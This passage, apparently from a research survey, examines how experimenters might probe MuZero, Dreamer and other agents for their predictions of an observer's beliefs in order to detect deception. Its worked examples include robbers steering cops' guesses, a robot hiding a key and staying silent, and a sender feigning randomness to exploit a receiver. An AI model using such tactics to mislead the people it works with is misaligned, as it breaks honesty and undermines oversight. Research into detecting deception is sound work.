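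The separation did not necessarily mean the predictions were bad. In a test with one run per setting, all the agents still solved MountainCar when they received a real observation only every tenth step. The dynamics function may have represented the same situation differently from the encoder, in a form the prediction function had also learned to use. A belief probe fitted only to encoded states would not have been trained on that form.

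Tian and colleagues explain one way this can arise. In their setting, rotating a latent state does not change the cost it predicts, so the encoder and a one-step dynamics model can settle on differently rotated coordinates. They correct this by fitting a matrix that maps predicted states onto encoded ones. An experimenter could try the same with a frozen MuZero agent:

$$S_k=\arg\min_S\sum_t\big\lVert S z_t^k-z_{t+k}^0\big\rVert^2.$$

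They would then apply the original probe to $S_k z_t^k$. Fitting the matrix needs no belief labels, but a matrix can correct only a linear mismatch. Tian and colleagues also note that MuZero avoids the rotation problem by predicting several steps ahead. De Vries and colleagues' MountainCar agents trained on three-step rollouts and still showed the separation, so rotation may not fully explain it.

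The other option is to fit a separate probe at each depth $k$, using the beliefs from recorded episodes as labels. This is safer for MuZero than for Dreamer, because MuZero's rollouts contain no random events that could differ from the recording. But the probe might still do some of the forecasting itself. To check, the experimenter can fit another probe to $z_t^0$ and the planned actions. If that probe predicts the beliefs equally well, the rollout has added nothing the probe could not work out itself.

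De Vries and colleagues also trained with a contrastive loss, which penalises the distance between predicted and encoded states. This brought the paths much closer together. It sped up learning on MountainCar but had no clear benefit on CartPole, the other task. An experimenter who can train the agent could add this loss to make probing easier, but would then be studying a modified MuZero.

### Predictions for honest actions

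Judging deception requires comparing what the agent did with an alternative, often an honest action that the agent rarely takes. MuZero's model is likely to be least reliable for rarely taken actions.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the environment gave. For an agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened, up to ten steps (five in Breakout).

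They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and every sequence of four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error. Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the policies the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. When the search used the model without the learned policy's guidance, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They suggest that the learned policy normally keeps the search where the model is accurate.

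A trained signaller in the war game always defends, so its model has few recent examples of retreating. The belief predicted after a retreat could therefore be inaccurate even if the belief predicted after a defence is accurate, which would make the difference $\Delta$ between them unreliable. The probe may also make errors on the unfamiliar latent state after a retreat.

The experimenter can make the agent retreat in some test episodes, encode what it observes next, and compare the reading from that encoding with the one from the rollout. If the readings agree after defences but not after retreats, $\Delta$ is unreliable. A checkpoint from earlier in training, when the agent still retreated sometimes, would probably predict retreats better, but the agent might also have had different intentions then.

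According to *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), MuZero's values can also be biased when it plans with a new policy in a stochastic environment. This can happen because the model learns what usually follows a sequence of actions, but the agent may have chosen the later actions in response to something it saw in between.

Suppose the robot moves the key, and the person looks back through the window in one episode out of five. This time, the robot can see whether the person looks, and it confesses if they do and stays silent otherwise. In the recordings, "move the key, then stay silent" always ends with the person sure that the key is in the red box, so a probe of MuZero's rollout should read about 1. If the robot stayed silent whether or not the person looked, the average would be 0.8. The reading for "move the key, then confess" would also be misleading, because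 the recordings contain confessions only to people who already knew. To avoid the error, a model has to determine whether the person looked before it processes the next action, as Dreamer's random draws can do.

### Decoding predicted boards and screens

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* is the most detailed attempt so far to decode MuZero's rollouts. Guei, Ju, Chen and Wu trained one agent for each of five games, with a decoder that turned latent states back into boards or screens. They compared the decoded predictions with what happened after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps.

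In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards were accurate for a few steps but blurry after 20. The Atari games were harder, especially for small moving objects. Predictions from five steps earlier stayed close to the real game, but predictions from the start did not. This may be because the agents had trained on five-step rollouts. If the person returns 20 steps after the robot moves the key, the experimenter might need to train the agent on longer rollouts.

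These results describe a modified MuZero. The researchers trained the decoder together with the agent, so the reconstruction loss also shaped the latent states. In the Atari games, they added a consistency loss that aligns predicted and encoded states. They also trained ordinary agents, but used them only to compare playing strength:

| Game | Reconstruction weight | Consistency weight | Strength with decoder | Strength without |
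|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | 0 | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1 | 0 | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 25 | 1 | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 25 | 1 | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 25 | 1 | 19.7 | 20.1 |

(The board games use Elo ratings, with the ordinary agent set to 1,000, and the Atari games use average scores.)

The paper concludes that the decoder does not significantly affect play. But the decoder could still change the latent states, because many different models can support equally good planning.

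In further tests, the added losses mattered less in Go than in Breakout. In Go, the decoded boards were clear at every reconstruction weight from 0.1 to 2, with misplaced stones only at weights below 1, and the consistency loss made almost no difference. In Breakout, the decoded screens were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, and the consistency loss made them markedly clearer. The Breakout results are therefore poor evidence about what an ordinary MuZero agent stores. The Go results are better evidence, but even the lowest weight could have changed the latent states. Fitting a decoder to a frozen ordinary agent would settle what such an agent stores.

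The decoder also failed to show the ball in Breakout, even when it decoded a state straight from the representation function. The agent almost certainly used information about the ball, because it scored well in a game that depends on hitting it. The ball covers few pixels, so the decoder could leave it out with little increase in error. Failing to decode a belief would likewise be weak evidence that the belief is absent.

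### Where to read the tree

MuZero computes the latent states in its search tree while choosing an action, which is an advantage over Dreamer, where the experimenter has to generate the rollouts. A probe at the root reads what the agent thinks the observer believes now. A probe at the node below an action reads the belief predicted one step later, and probes at deeper nodes read beliefs predicted further ahead. To summarise the readings at one depth, the experimenter can weight each node by its visit count, which favours the later actions that the agent is most likely to take.

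Some nodes in the search tree need to be left out, because MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root and the tree can contain impossible events. In Gomoku, Guei and colleagues found nodes where a player had placed a stone on an occupied point or kept playing after the game had ended. The boards decoded from these nodes were blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. A sensible value therefore doesn't guarantee that a node's latent state describes a possible situation, or that a belief reading from it means anything.

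In ordinary MuZero, a single step can include both the agent's action and the observer's reply. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes how Stochastic MuZero separates them by adding an afterstate, a latent state for the moment after the agent's action and before the environment's random response. As *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains, the search tree alternates between ordinary states and afterstates, and at each afterstate the search draws an outcome according to its predicted probability. If the observer's reply is among those outcomes, the afterstate is probably the best place to read the belief that the agent's action is about to exploit. The nodes after each reply can then show whether the agent expects the observer to be unsure, or sure in one direction or the other.

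The model may blur that distinction if its training penalises variation. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that this happens when a stochastic model draws its outcomes independently of the real ones and trains on MuZero's value loss. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is

$$\big(\mathbb E[\hat v]-\mathbb E[v]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat v).$$

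Suppose a target attacks half the time, so the signaller's true value is 0 or 2. A model that correctly draws each value half the time has a variance of 1, while one that always predicts 1 has no variance. The loss includes this variance, so training favours the second model, even though a value of 1 never occurs. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by estimating the variance from several draws and subtracting it. They also prove that a deterministic model can predict one-step values correctly in a stochastic environment. Good planning is therefore not evidence that the latent states distinguish between the observer's possible beliefs.

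The tree may also contain no node for the honest action. Suppose the learned policy gives retreating a probability of 0.001. After 50 simulations, an untried retreat scores only about 0.009, so the search will not select it if defending has a rescaled value of even 0.1. The experimenter can still apply the dynamics function to the retreat and probe the result. That reading would show what the model predicts for the retreat, but the agent did not compute this prediction when it chose to defend.

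## Agents that store an observer's belief explicitly

An experimenter who builds the agent can give an observer's belief its own variable and read that, instead of searching the agent's latent states for the belief. Researchers have done this in planners, in agents that simulate other agents, and in a program that plays poker. Some learned world models now include something similar. But the variable differs a good deal between these designs, and in some it does not contain what any actual observer believes.

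### Adding the belief to the planner's state

In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu define a planner's state as a pair $(s,B)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $B$ is what the observer currently believes about the agent's intentions. The designer supplies a rule $f$ for how the belief changes and a belief-induced reward $L$, which depends on the belief as well as on the state and action. The planner then solves

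$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\sum_t L(s_t,B_t,a_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\quad B_{t+1}\sim f(\cdot\mid s_t,B_t,a_t).$$

Changing the observer's mind becomes an ordinary move, like walking to another square, and standard planning methods can work out when it pays.

In their main example, robbers move around a grid with three banks, one of which is their target. The cops always have a guess about which bank is the target. For each step the robbers spend there, they gain 10 if the guess is wrong and lose 10 if it is right. After each step, the cops keep their guess with probability 0.9. Otherwise they switch to a bank that the robbers have just moved closer to or are standing in, if there is one.

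Robbers who go straight to the target and stay there lose almost 10 per step on average, because the cops eventually guess correctly and then have no reason to change their minds. Under the optimal policy, which earns about 3.9 per step, the robbers stay at the target until the cops guess it, walk towards another bank until the cops change their guess, and then go back.

Suppose the cops have just guessed correctly. If the robbers stay where they are, the guess will still be correct five steps later. If the robbers spend those five steps walking towards a second bank without getting closer to the third, the cops will have switched their guess to the second bank with probability $1-0.9^5$, or about 0.41. The difference $\Delta$ in predicted belief between the two plans is therefore about 0.41.

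In this version, the planner receives the cops' real guess at every step, so $B$ is the observer's first-order belief and the robbers have nothing to estimate. Ornik and Topcu also consider robbers who cannot see the guess. These robbers keep a probability for each guess the cops might have, and update it with the same rule:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{t+1}(B')=\sum_B f(B'\mid s_t,B,a_t)\,\Pr\nolimits_t(B).$$

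This is a second-order belief, and the robbers still do much better with it than by going straight to the target. But the estimate leaves out some evidence, because the simulated robbers do not conclude from losing 10 at the target that the cops have guessed correctly. A named variable can therefore hold a worse estimate than the agent's experience would support.

The rule $f$ may also be wrong about the cops. Robbers who knew only that the switching probability was between 0.05 and 0.2, and planned for the worst case, earned about 3.5 per step when it was 0.1. Robbers who assumed it was 0.1 earned clearly less than they could have when the true value differed from 0.1 by more than 0.1.

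In other planners, the observer's belief is about the agent's reward function or type. Cao and colleagues describe a version in which the observer has beliefs about which of several reward functions the agent is pursuing. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a model by Miura and Zilberstein in which a function $B$ takes the history and returns the belief that the agent assumes the observer has about its type. Miura and Zilberstein used the model to make agents' goals easier to recognise and their behaviour easier to predict. Storing an observer's belief is therefore not in itself a sign of deception, since an agent designed to be understood by people also needs such an estimate.

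### Simulating the observer

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a decision-maker who cannot see the full state. An interactive POMDP replaces the update rule with a model of the observer as an agent. The original agent keeps a probability distribution over pairs $(s,\theta)$, where $s$ is the state and $\theta=(\psi,b)$ is the observer's type. The persona $\psi$ covers what the observer wants and can perceive, and $b$ is what the observer believes, which may include beliefs about the original agent.

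Each agent has a fixed depth, so the nesting is finite. An agent of depth −1 does not model anyone. An agent of depth 0 assumes that others have depth −1, and an agent of depth 1 estimates the beliefs of an agent of depth 0.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) shows how the extra depth allows deception. A sender gets one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share, in tenths. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver has depth 0 and considers three kinds of sender. One makes random offers, and the other two try to keep as much as they can but have different limits on how much they will give up.

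The receiver does best to refuse low offers from a sender with a limit until they improve, but it should accept any offer from a random sender, because refusing achieves nothing. A sender of depth 1 can simulate this reasoning and pretend to be random. It starts with a fairly high offer, which a sender with a limit would be unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver attributes the low offers to chance and keeps accepting.

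The numbers for the first offer are easy to reconstruct. Suppose that the receiver begins by giving each kind of sender a probability of one third, and that senders with limits choose with the same amount of randomness as the receiver. They then offer nothing with probability 0.632 and half the money with probability 0.0043, while a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 0.091. By Bayes' rule,

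$$p(\text{random}\mid\text{offer } 0.5)=\frac{0.091}{0.091+2\times0.0043}\approx0.91,\qquad p(\text{random}\mid\text{offer } 0)=\frac{0.091}{0.091+2\times0.632}\approx0.07.$$

A sender that simulates the receiver can make this comparison before it chooses and work out how much it will gain in later rounds from each belief the receiver might hold. In the simulations, deceptive senders kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's limit.

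This agent's model contains the whole chain from action to belief to reward, as Ward and colleagues' subjective definition of intending to change a belief requires. Alon and colleagues define a policy as deceptive if it earns the deceiver at least as much as any other policy, leads the victim to consider some wrong type at least as probable as the true one, and gets the victim to act in the deceiver's favour.

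The condition about false belief is too easy to satisfy if taken literally. A receiver of depth 0 considers only senders of depth −1, so it gives no probability to the sender it is facing, however honestly that sender behaves. In practice, Alon and colleagues compare the receiver's probability for "random" with its probability for the two kinds of sender with limits, both of which want the same things as the deceiver. Unlike the literal condition, this comparison depends on how the sender behaves.

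They also built a receiver that checks whether the sender's offers fit its model's predictions. If they do not, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and switches to a defensive policy. This reduced exploitation. A sender still simulating the ordinary receiver would go on storing "the receiver thinks I am random" after the receiver had become suspicious. As with the unnoticed window, the variable would match what the sender expected the receiver to believe, but not what the receiver actually believed.

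### Public beliefs in poker

A public belief state records what everyone can see in a game, together with the probabilities that an outsider who knew the players' strategies would give to each player's private information. It does not describe any particular observer. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses public belief states in ReBeL, a program that learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before it acts.

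They explain the idea with a simple card game. Each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Suppose that only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, which takes 156 numbers. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each player has each card, and everyone gets the same answer.

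No player has private information in the referee's version, so its state consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. If the players know one another's strategies, they learn nothing new from the announcements, and the two games are strategically identical. ReBeL can therefore search through public belief states much as a chess program searches through positions.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a hand of Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the first player always checks (declines to bet) with a jack or a queen, and checks two thirds of the time with a king. After a check, the probabilities for the first player's card are

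$$p(\text{J},\text{Q},\text{K}\mid\text{check})\propto\tfrac13\times\big(1,\;1,\;\tfrac23\big),\quad\text{which gives}\quad(0.375,\;0.375,\;0.25).$$

Garrido-Merchán describes this as the second player's belief, but the second player also has a card and can rule it out. The probabilities for the first player's card therefore depend on who is looking:

| Observer | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
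| Outsider who sees no cards | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Second player, holding the jack | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second player, holding the queen | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second player, holding the king | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

To get an opponent's belief from a public belief state, an experimenter has to add what the opponent knows privately. Suppose the first player has the king, so the opponent has the jack or the queen. With either card, the opponent will assign a probability of 0.4 to the first player having the king after a check. After a bet, the opponent will be certain of it, because this strategy bets only with the king. The predicted error $\varepsilon$ for this proposition is therefore −0.6 for checking and 0 for betting.

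Checking with a king looks like deception, and it does mislead the opponent in that hand, but the opponent's beliefs are correct on average over many hands. When the second player holds the queen and sees a check, they believe there is a 40% chance that the first player has the king, and the first player does have it 40% of the time. The beliefs are accurate because public belief states assume that the strategies are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

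Real opponents can be mistaken. An opponent who thinks that players always bet with a king will give the king a probability of 0 after a check. When that opponent holds the queen, this will be wrong in 40% of those hands. The public belief state would still lead to a probability of 0.4, so an agent trying to exploit the mistake would need to store a separate estimate of what the opponent believes.

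ReBeL's variable can also differ from its opponent's beliefs because ReBeL has no information about how a new opponent plays. Its search improves the strategies over many iterations. In a real game, it picks one iteration at random and updates the variable as if everyone were using the strategies from that iteration. Brown and colleagues prove that, on average, this comes close to equilibrium play in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. But the probabilities an experimenter read from the variable during a game would depend on which iteration was picked.

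ReBeL can beat an expert without an accurate record of what that expert believes. Over 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), with a standard deviation of 0.069.

### Learned models with a place for other players

ReBeL needs the rules of the game in order to search. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, present LAMIR, which learns a model in the style of MuZero instead. It encodes what each player has seen as a separate latent state, and its dynamics function predicts both players' latent states together:

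$$(z^1_{t+1},\,z^2_{t+1},\,r_t,\,d_t)=g(z^1_t,\,z^2_t,\,a^1_t,\,a^2_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward and $d_t$ indicates whether the game has ended. Training uses complete records of games, including both players' private observations, and compares each predicted latent state with the encoding of what that player saw next. During play, the agent receives only its own observations, so it has to search over all the latent states either player could be in, given the public information.

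As in NashDreamer, the opponent's latent state represents the information they have but not the conclusions they draw from it. To estimate the opponent's belief about the agent, an experimenter would have to weight each of the agent's possible latent states by how likely the agent's strategy was to produce the public events from that state, as in the poker hand. The result would again be the belief of an observer who knew the agent's strategy.

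In large games, LAMIR also discards some of what each player knows. It keeps only a limited number of latent states per player for each public situation, and groups situations that are similar by a chosen measure, such as which actions are legal. In Goofspiel, the card game in the main tests, players bid cards for prizes. In this version, they learn who won each round but not what the other player bid. A player can legally bid any card they have left.

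Suppose one player won an early round with a 3 and another won it with a 10. The first knows that the opponent has used a 1 or a 2, while the second has learned much less. If the two players later have the same cards left in the same public situation, grouping by legal actions gives them the same latent state. No probe of that state could recover the difference in what they believe.

Kubíček and Lisý compared LAMIR with RNaD, a method that trains a policy and does not search during play. They matched three training runs of LAMIR against six of RNaD and got these win rates:

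| Cards per player | LAMIR, grouping by legal actions | LAMIR, grouping by strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 62% |
| 13 | 61% | 58% |
| 15 | 80% | 62% |

(The second version groups situations in which a policy trained alongside the model would act similarly.)

The results show that searching with a learned model of both players helps, even with heavy grouping. They are not evidence that the model tracks opponents' beliefs, and the best result came from the version that would merge the two players in the example. LAMIR cannot represent chance events during a game, so it is not suited to poker.

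Haile calls SkyNet "belief-aware", but it did well without storing any belief. It adds two outputs to MuZero, which predict the winner and each player's finishing position, and it specifies whose point of view the network should take. In 1,000-game matches between versions at the same stage of training, SkyNet won up to 75.3% of games against ordinary MuZero, though it did worse early in training. Better play after such a change is therefore weak evidence that an agent has begun to represent what others believe.

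The closest design for Dreamer is Leroy-Stone's, which splits the stochastic part of the latent state into $u^{\text{env}}$ and $u^{\text{team}}$. The model reconstructs the observation from $u^{\text{env}}$ and predicts a teammate's next action from $u^{\text{team}}$. The actor and critic use both. In an earlier version, included in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Leroy-Stone describes the teammate component as an inferred mental state. Leroy-Stone has not reported experiments with either version.

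The training would not ensure that the component stores what its name suggests. Suppose one teammate walks to the red box to get a key they believe is there, and another walks to it to put something away. Their next actions are the same, so the model can match the training target without storing their different beliefs. In the earlier version, the part that predicts the action also receives the deterministic state $h_t$, so the model could keep everything it has learned about the teammate in $h_t$ and leave the named component almost empty.

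### Whether to name the variable

The case for an explicit variable is strongest when the agent cannot store an estimate of the observer's belief anywhere else. Ornik and Topcu's planner chooses its action using only the state of the world, the observer's belief and the time. If it walks towards the wrong bank, an experimenter can see exactly what change in the cops' guess it predicted and the value it assigned to that change, more clearly than any probe of a Dreamer agent could show.

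Suppose instead that the robot with the key has a learned policy with its own memory. Its designers also give it a variable for the person's belief, set by the rule that the person believes whatever they saw before leaving the room. The policy network receives this variable and the camera image. If people sometimes look back through the window during training, the network may learn that hiding the key does not work when there is a face at the window.

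The named variable would still show the person as certain of the red box, but the robot would be acting on a better estimate elsewhere in the network. Someone who relied on the variable would think the robot expected to fool a person it could see watching. The experimenter would still have to probe the rest of the network and check whether changing the variable changed what the robot did.

Defining the observer's belief as an explicit variable also commits the designer to a model of the observer before the agent has met one. Suttle and colleagues' observer would keep expecting nearly the most efficient route no matter how many detours it saw. That is a reasonable simplification for a planning problem, but a robot that works with people will meet some who learn its habits and others who don't, and a learned estimate could adapt to both.

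Another difficulty is getting training data. A network that has to learn the update rule needs some record of what the observer saw or believed, whereas a rule written by hand needs no labels. Moreno and colleagues' agents and LAMIR both get this record from a simulator, but nobody has such a record for a person walking around a building.

Belief labels may not be necessary. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that treats people's beliefs as hidden variables and infers them without examples of correct beliefs. It often predicted people's actions as well as or better than methods that rely on belief labels or feedback. According to the paper, however, these tests covered single decisions with only a few mutually exclusive beliefs. Predicting an action correctly also doesn't establish that the inferred belief was right, as the example of the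 two teammates at the red box shows.

For testing whether probing works, an explicit design is probably most useful as a source of exact labels. An experimenter could train a Dreamer agent on the cops-and-robbers game and let it see its own position and rewards but not the cops' guess. The guess directly affects the reward, so the agent would benefit from tracking it.

The experimenter wrote the cops' update rule and can therefore calculate what an agent that understood the game would believe at every step. Just after losing 10 at the target, the agent should be certain that the cops had guessed correctly. After five steps that bring it closer to another bank but not to the third, it should assign a probability of $0.9^5$, or 0.59, to the cops still having the right bank. A probe that recovered both figures, and the values in between, would have found either an estimate of the cops' belief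 or something that varies in exactly the same way.

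## Evidence that learners come to represent other agents' hidden states

Ornik and Topcu gave their planner a variable for tracking the cops' guess. A Dreamer or MuZero agent would have to learn such a variable without having it built in.

Theory gives a reason to expect some agents to represent other agents' hidden states. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalise across a wide enough range of simple goal-directed tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and see only part of their surroundings. If the environment includes an observer whose reactions affect the tasks, the model has to cover those reactions. But a robot trained only to hide one key is not general in this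 sense, and might succeed while knowing very little about the person it hides the key from.

### Predicting actions based on false beliefs

*Machine Theory of Mind* was an early test of what a network can learn about beliefs from behaviour alone. Its network, ToMnet, learned to predict the actions of agents moving around small grids. Each agent had a favourite object but did best to visit a subgoal before collecting it, and most agents could see only the 5-by-5 block of squares around them. When an agent reached the subgoal, the other objects had a one in ten chance of swapping places.

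In a version of the Sally–Anne task, the researchers led an agent past its favourite object to the subgoal and then swapped the objects. Agents close enough to see the swap became much less likely to turn back to where the favourite object had been, while agents further away turned back as they would have without a swap. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including swaps that the agent missed, and it predicted both patterns, though it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. The results were similar when ToMnet was trained without any swaps.

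In this experiment, ToMnet predicted actions, and the researchers did not decode a belief from it. It may have represented what each agent believed, but a simpler rule that gave little weight to distant changes could have produced many of the same predictions.

To get ToMnet to predict beliefs, the researchers had to supply labels. They trained the observed agents to report their beliefs about where each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports. The reports came from an extra output that used the same memory as the agent's policy but did not affect the policy. ToMnet therefore estimated another agent's first-order belief only as that output reported it. Labels are still the usual solution, as with Doering and colleagues' simulated pedestrians.

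ToMnet also took no actions and earned no rewards. It always saw the whole grid, whereas a robot has only a limited view from which to work out what a person can see. The researchers left both limiting ToMnet's view and using it inside acting agents to future work.

### Partners whose hidden traits affect the reward

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) probed agents that acted for reward. Three agents had to cover three landmarks and could not agree in advance on who would go where. A linear probe of one agent's first hidden layer predicted another agent's final landmark with 50 to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. A probe of the agent's observations did worse, so the network had made the information easier to decode.

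The probe recovered destinations rather than beliefs, and some of its accuracy may have come from information about the agent's own plan. If all three agents end up at different landmarks, a probe that can decode only the agent's own destination will still predict each partner's correctly half the time.

The agents could also succeed without predicting one another. When they always trained together, each settled on a favourite landmark, and one went to the third landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the three covered all the landmarks. Its partners' hidden layers didn't have to represent where it was going, because its destination was nearly always the same. Matiisen and colleagues then paired each agent with two new agents that always went to fixed landmarks. When only the third landmark was free, the two agents that usually went elsewhere completed the task in 2 or 3% of episodes. The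 researchers had to shuffle the agents' roles in every training episode to get informative probe results.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, using only reward, to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. Each agent's partner had one speed for putting ingredients in the pot and another for serving, and the researchers varied both speeds between partners. The agent couldn't see these speeds directly, but it had an extra action that set which job the partner did. To make the most soup, it had to find out what each partner was good at.

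The researchers recorded the agents' memory states while they were paired with 46 partners in five kitchens, and fitted linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from those states. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience with the partner. The probes were most accurate for agents that had trained with many partners and could set the partner's job. They were less accurate for agents that had trained with a single partner, and least accurate for agents that had trained with many partners but could not influence them.

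The probes recovered some information about a partner's speed even from agents that had trained with a single partner and so had never needed to tell partners apart. A partner's speed affects what the agent sees, and a recurrent network will carry some of that forward whether or not it is useful. The evidence for a learned model of the partner is therefore the difference in probe performance between training conditions, since a probe can partly succeed without such a model.

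Even the gap could overstate the effect of influence. An agent that assigns jobs by speed may remember its assignments, so a probe could infer the partner's speed from the agent's record of its own decision. The agents without influence had a partner that apparently switched jobs only halfway through, so until then they had seen it do just one of the two. The researchers also kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen, which leaves few agents to compare.

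Two further results support their interpretation. In one experiment, the researchers switched the partner halfway through an episode from one that was faster with ingredients to one that was faster at serving. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent reassigned the work, and the agent's memory states moved towards those from episodes with the second type of partner. In another, the researchers made the agent itself faster, and it settled on a policy that ignored the partner's speeds, since it had little reason to learn about them when it could manage well enough alone.

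Agents may not need to see their partners to adapt to them. In a version where each agent could see only its own square, agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode with unfamiliar partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner. However, this comparison measures performance, not what the agents' memories contained.

The probes recovered an ability, which stays the same whatever the agent does, whereas a belief can change each time the observer sees something. The agents also set their partner's job directly, so they could influence the partner without changing what it believed. They had no world model, so there were no rollouts in which to look for a prediction. Mon-Williams and colleagues leave open whether agents like these could learn to represent how others perceive them.

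### Separate codes for interacting automata

Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents could learn about their partners only through reward, which makes them more like MuZero than Dreamer. The closer comparison for Dreamer is a network that learns by predicting what it will observe. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by two automata that respond to each other. Each automaton has a hidden memory state. After receiving the other's latest symbol, it emits a symbol and moves to a new memory state according to fixed probabilities. The transformers saw the symbols from both automata but not their memory states.

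An ideal predictor would maintain a belief about both memories and update it by Bayes' rule. Let $R$ be the first automaton's memory, $S$ the second's, and $X$ the symbol from the second that the first is about to receive. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the belief about $R$ starts out independent of the belief about $S$ and $X$, it stays independent:

$$\eta_t^{R,S,X}=\eta_t^{R}\otimes\eta_t^{S,X}.$$

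The predictor can therefore store one belief for each automaton and multiply them when it needs the joint probability. In the main experiment, the first automaton had three memory states, and the second had two memory states and two symbols. A joint belief over the $3\times2\times2=12$ combinations needs 11 numbers, while two separate beliefs need $2+3=5$.

Linear probes recovered both beliefs from the trained transformer with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. This is less impressive than it looks, because probes of an untrained network reached at least 0.83 when the researchers swapped the automata's roles. That is presumably because the sequences were only eight steps long, and even random weights preserve a lot of information about so few symbols.

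Their intervention provides stronger evidence that the network used the beliefs. They first described the network's activations $z$ as a sum of contributions from the two beliefs:

$$z\approx c+E_1b_1+E_2b_2.$$

To replace $b_1$ with a belief $b_1'$ from another sequence, they added $E_1(b_1'-b_1)$ to the activations and left the other belief alone. They then compared the network's next prediction with the target, which is what Bayes' rule predicts from the new pair of beliefs. With $D$ as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the share of the gap that the change closed was

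$$1-\frac{D(\text{edited prediction}\,\Vert\,\text{target})}{D(\text{original prediction}\,\Vert\,\text{target})}.$$

This was about 98%. Moving only partway towards the new belief gave intermediate predictions that were also close to those of Bayes' rule.

The choice of direction was crucial because a direction a probe found could track the belief accurately and still have little effect on the network's predictions. The researchers therefore fitted $E_1$ and $E_2$ separately. An experimenter who pushed a Dreamer agent's latent state along a probe's direction and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the agent did not use the belief.

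The intervention did not work for every process. In two pairs that included one type of automaton, the changes closed 69 to 90% of the gap in three of four cases. In the fourth, the edit moved the prediction further from the target, for a score of −41%, and Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why.

The separation also depends on the predictor seeing every symbol that both automata emit. If one automaton's symbols are hidden, the predictor has to infer them, and its beliefs about the two automata's memories become dependent on each other. In an experiment with larger automata, hiding one automaton's symbols raised the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the ideal belief from 8 to about 22. For the trained networks' activations, the average rose from 16 to about 27. A robot usually misses some of what a person sees and does, so its estimate of the person's belief may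 be mixed up with its estimates of other things and harder to change without changing those too.

The probes in these experiments recovered a belief about each automaton's memory state. This would be a second-order belief if the memory state were itself a belief, but the memories only determine which symbols are likely to come next. The network also took no actions, so it could not affect what either automaton did. Training constantly pushed the network to track the memories, because they affected its predictions at every step, whereas the person with the key may reveal their belief only once in an episode.

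Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, found related evidence in a less artificial setting by training a GPT-style model on records of poker hands. Probes, most of them nonlinear, recovered a hand's rank and its equity, which is roughly its chance of winning. The probes' outputs correlated with theoretical belief states, but these states concern the cards, not what an opponent thinks about them.

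### Reusing one code for nested beliefs

For beliefs about beliefs, the closest evidence comes from language models. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Anna believes a red cup is blue, and had them complete a sentence with either the colour Anna has in mind or the real one. The researchers then looked for a small subspace of the model's activations that controlled the answer, meaning that copying its contents from a "red" text into a "blue" one would change the answer to red.

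Steele and colleagues use the psychologists' numbering, in which first-order questions are about what Anna thinks and second-order questions are about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Answering a first-order question already requires the kind of estimate that the robot needs to make about the person.

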